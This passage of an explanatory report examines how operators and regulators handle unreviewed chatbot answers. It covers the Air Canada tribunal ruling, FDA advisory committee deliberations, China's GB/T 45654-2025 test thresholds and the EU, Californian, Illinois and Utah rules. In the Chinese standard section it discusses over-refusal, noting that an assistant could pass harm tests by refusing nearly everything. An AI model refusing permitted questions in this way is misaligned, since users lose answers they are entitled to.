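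The log is also deleted after 12 months, and a mistake in someone's tax can take longer than that to be discovered. By then the team could no longer look up what the assistant had told that person or search for others who got the same answer. LITRG advises people to take screenshots.

The hardest faults to find are wrong answers that look right. In the 2023 experiment, nearly 70% of surveyed users found GOV.UK Chat useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The assistant was considerably more accurate by the time of the app pilot, but the figures were similar, at 73% and 64%. The surveys were small and covered different groups, but they suggest that an operator can't tell from satisfaction ratings whether its answers are right. A user who is confidently told "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" is likely to be pleased, at least until they learn that the answer was wrong.

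Automatic monitoring may miss such answers too. If the check compares each answer only with the pages the model received, it can't detect that the answer leaves out an exception on a page the search never found. An official who knows the rules could notice the omission, but only if they happen to read that answer.

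## What do regulators and courts require of unreviewed answers?

A student who misses a deadline because of the council's assistant may demand that the council cover her loss. Operators who might have to pay for such losses have a reason to prevent errors, but they can choose how. In health care and a few other fields, regulators also want assistants tested before release or supervised during use, and some laws forbid unreviewed answers for certain purposes.

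### Paying for a wrong answer

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page that said the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within the 90 days and sent a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused a refund.

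In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected that argument, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

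Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the answer was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The same reasoning would count against an operator that expects users to verify answers by following the citations.

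Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so nobody established whether the chatbot had generated its answer. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a badly written reviewed answer. The evidence of reasonable care might differ, because an operator with a script can show who approved the text, while one with generated answers would have to point to its tests, checks and monitoring.

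The ruling has limited force. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, for example by relying on contract terms without submitting them.

Later American cases have concerned developers more than operators. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. The court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the answer. The decision offers the council little reassurance, because claimants visit its website for official information and are likely to act on it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims that a companion chatbot's defective design had contributed to her son's suicide.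 The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on liability.

Liability also depends on someone noticing the error and thinking it worth a claim. Moffatt had a screenshot and a written refusal, but most of the council's students would have neither.

### Why the FDA finds open-ended answers hard to test

The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease, and how strictly it does so depends partly on the software's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it. The FDA's paper for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), explains how generated answers make that purpose harder to determine.

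One of its examples is an app in which people enter a herb and a drug to look up published information about taking them together. The FDA generally leaves such apps alone because the risk is low. A generative version with the same stated purpose could still tell a patient to switch to a different herb or drug, which is treatment advice, a function the FDA normally regulates. It could also invent an interaction.

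Testing is difficult for related reasons. The FDA considers it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input. Many makers also build on another company's model, so they may not know what data it was trained on or be able to prevent changes to it, but they remain responsible for the device. When the FDA wrote the paper, it had not authorised any AI device whose model continues to learn after release.

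A scripted device's good record may not help its maker bring a generative successor to the US market. Makers get many devices onto that market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA thinks a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from a non-generative one with the same purpose, so its maker might not be able to use this route.

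### What the advisory committee wanted

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that makers report how repeatable a device's outputs are, how often it hallucinates or makes other errors, and how serious the errors are. It also wanted stress tests, attention to edge cases and a monitoring plan that the FDA could examine before release. Members discussed an interim phase before large-scale deployment. They considered a trained human in the loop essential to safety, but reviewers miss so many errors that human review would need testing too.

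The committee members disagreed about what should happen when people use a device for an untested purpose. In *Generative AI*, Craven (2024) quotes Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics, as saying that models "can do a lot more than they're being tested to do". He suggested that the committee discuss banning such uses or monitoring them closely. Thomas Maddox, a professor of medicine, objected that the FDA approves a drug or device for a purpose and then lets clinicians decide how to use it. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that patients use alone, because no clinician decides how it is used.

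In November 2025 the committee turned to mental health. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) states that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health. The agency asked the committee to imagine a doctor prescribing a language-model chatbot to an adult with major depression. The patient has refused ordinary therapy and will use the chatbot at home. The FDA then changed the scenario in steps. The table summarises the responses in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

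| Version of the chatbot | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| A doctor prescribes it to an adult | Trials that begin with clinicians' oversight and count missed warning signs |
| Adults with a diagnosis can buy it without a prescription | Use for mild depression only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| It diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or call for help when unsure |
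| It diagnoses and treats several conditions | A very high standard of evidence and substantial long-term research |
| A doctor prescribes it to a child | Large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians |

Regulators require more evidence as human involvement decreases. When the FDA asked a committee about children, its members at first said nothing. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said its chair, Ami Bhatt, according to Law360.

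The committee also wanted trials to compare chatbots with a stronger control than a waiting list. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that an autonomous device might have to perform as well as one with human involvement. The Therabot trial used a waiting list and its staff read every reply, so it met neither condition.

### Examining a chatbot like a doctor

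The FDA published its next proposals in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and invited public comment (FDA, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the paper rates risk on two scales. One measures what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

Giving a patient a general description of a drug is near the bottom of the first scale, and prescribing the drug is at the top. A conversation can move up the scale as it continues. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is therefore considering how to assess whole conversations, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less of an instruction.

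Since nobody can test every input, the agency is exploring an approach based on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages:

1. Benchmarks test the device's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to cope with new situations, without involving patients.
2. Clinical confirmation tests whether it also works in realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, the maker could use past patient data, people acting as patients, or a full trial. It could also run the device in "shadow" mode, where it answers real cases but its answers do not affect care.

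The comparison with doctors is reasonable up to a point. Examiners can't ask a medical student everything either, so they infer from a sample of answers that the student understands the subject. This inference is riskier for a language model, whose answer may change when someone rewords the question. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes little in that time.

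The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but monitoring tends to miss wrong answers that look right. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already complained that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. He added that companies might cite an authorisation to defend themselves when injured patients seek compensation.

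None of this is binding yet. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the official in charge has said the goal is formal guidance. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has given at least two generative devices a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale. Both devices write draft reports on chest X-rays for a physician to check, so their output would be reviewed before anyone relied on it.

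### China's pass mark

Neither of the committee's summaries suggests a maximum error rate. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, does set numerical criteria for generative services offered to the public. It is formally a recommendation, but providers use it for the safety assessments that many services need before launch.

| What the test covers | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
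|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

At 10,000 answers a day, a 90% pass rate would permit 1,000 unacceptable answers. If every question deserved an answer, the limit on refusals would permit up to 500 false refusals.

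The first figure would apply only if the public's questions were like those in the test. The main question bank covers 31 risks, such as incitement, discrimination and violations of privacy, and its questions are meant to provoke bad answers. If one in 100 of the questions the council receives were equally provocative, and the assistant handled all the others well, the same pass rate would permit ten unacceptable answers a day.

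However, the standard is a poor test of ordinary accuracy. Only the last two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful content, mainly in specialised services such as medical information, and the question bank can include as few as 20 questions on each. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on inaccurate content, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A service could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. The council would need a separate pass mark for deadlines.

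The limits on refusals are a better idea for the council to copy. An assistant could pass a test for harmful answers by refusing nearly everything, but it would then fail the third row. That row includes questions on sensitive subjects such as history and religion, so a service can't block those subjects entirely.

### Do fixed tests go out of date?

Any fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time because developers can train a model to do well on it, users start asking about new things, and the supplier changes the model. At the 2025 meeting, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially for an agency with the FDA's limited resources.

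Other speakers favored continuous testing. Two MIT researchers wanted the FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a model, for example by simulating a crisis. This would make it harder for developers to prepare for the questions. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, thought developers should do this testing themselves and the FDA should audit how they do it. His proposal needs fewer public staff but relies on companies to look hard for faults in their own products.

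The FDA already lets a maker describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan and then make them without the further application they would otherwise need. The FDA would look at the limits on automatic updates and at how the maker will track performance and inform users. Such a plan suits a maker that controls its own model, but a company that rents one can hardly describe in advance what its supplier will do once the pinned version expires.

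A fixed set of questions is still useful for regression tests, as long as the council also draws new questions regularly from recent conversations.

### Supervision in use

The EU's AI Act requires supervision of AI that it classes as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. If the council were in the EU, an assistant that only explained the rules would probably not be classed as high-risk, but one that assessed a particular claimant's entitlement might be.

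The EU AI Act requires the operator of a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer must design the system so that these people can interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The operator must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act does not generally require anyone to read an answer before the user does.

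An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, a more modest duty that has applied since 2 August 2026.

The Act gives human review a legal effect in one case. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The exemption sets no standard for how many errors the reviewer must catch.

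California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. They have to publish the procedure, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they made such referrals. This number will be hard to interpret. A chatbot that fails to recognise most crises will report few referrals, and so will one whose users are rarely in crisis. To tell the two apart, the state would also need an estimate of how many crises each chatbot missed. (The law excludes bots that serve only for customer service, so it would not cover the council's assistant.)

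### Limits on use

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI to help with a treatment plan only if they review and approve its output. Therapists may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and companies may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

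The law forbids unreviewed therapeutic answers, but it may also affect reviewed ones. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer their output from their input, so a scripted chatbot with a trained classifier might count as AI even if clinicians wrote all its answers.

In the same year, Utah instead gave companies that offer mental health chatbots a defense against certain claims if they have a documented safety policy. The policy must provide for testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to determine whether the chatbot poses any greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Few companies could show that the risk of rare harms is no greater, because they would need very large samples.

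Whether a therapy law applies to an app also depends on what counts as therapy. Most mental health apps present themselves as wellness products, which the FDA has not reviewed. Zuckerman told the committee that the distinction between wellness and therapy fails because a vulnerable user may quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company behind the wellness chatbot Ash, replied in effect that existing rules were enough for low-risk products, and asked the committee not to support overly prescriptive new ones.

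The main objection to strict limits is that they may leave people with no help. The patient in the FDA's scenario had consistently refused to see a therapist, and the committee agreed that such a device could help people in rural and under-resourced areas. Jacobson warned against allowing these chatbots only on prescription or for a single diagnosis, because many patients have several conditions and many people already use unregulated language models. If a rule keeps a carefully supervised chatbot off the market, some of these people will keep using a general one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar point for business, but acknowledges that a framework could be badly calibrated "in either direction".

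Those who favour limits reply that poor access to care does not make a bad answer safer. Several committee members feared a two-tier system in which underserved patients get a chatbot and everyone else gets a clinician. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a chatbot's warnings to seek help. Requiring a human in the loop may not be enough, because a company could hire too few people. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step in when its app detects a risk, therefore told the committee that the rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users.

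Some patients also have an alternative to generative chatbots. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI, including some for depression. A patient whose condition can be treated with a scripted device loses less from a ban on generated answers. People whose problems no script covers and who have no clinician to turn to lose most. The committee was most comfortable with treating mild symptoms, which would give some of these people access first but leave those with severe depression waiting.
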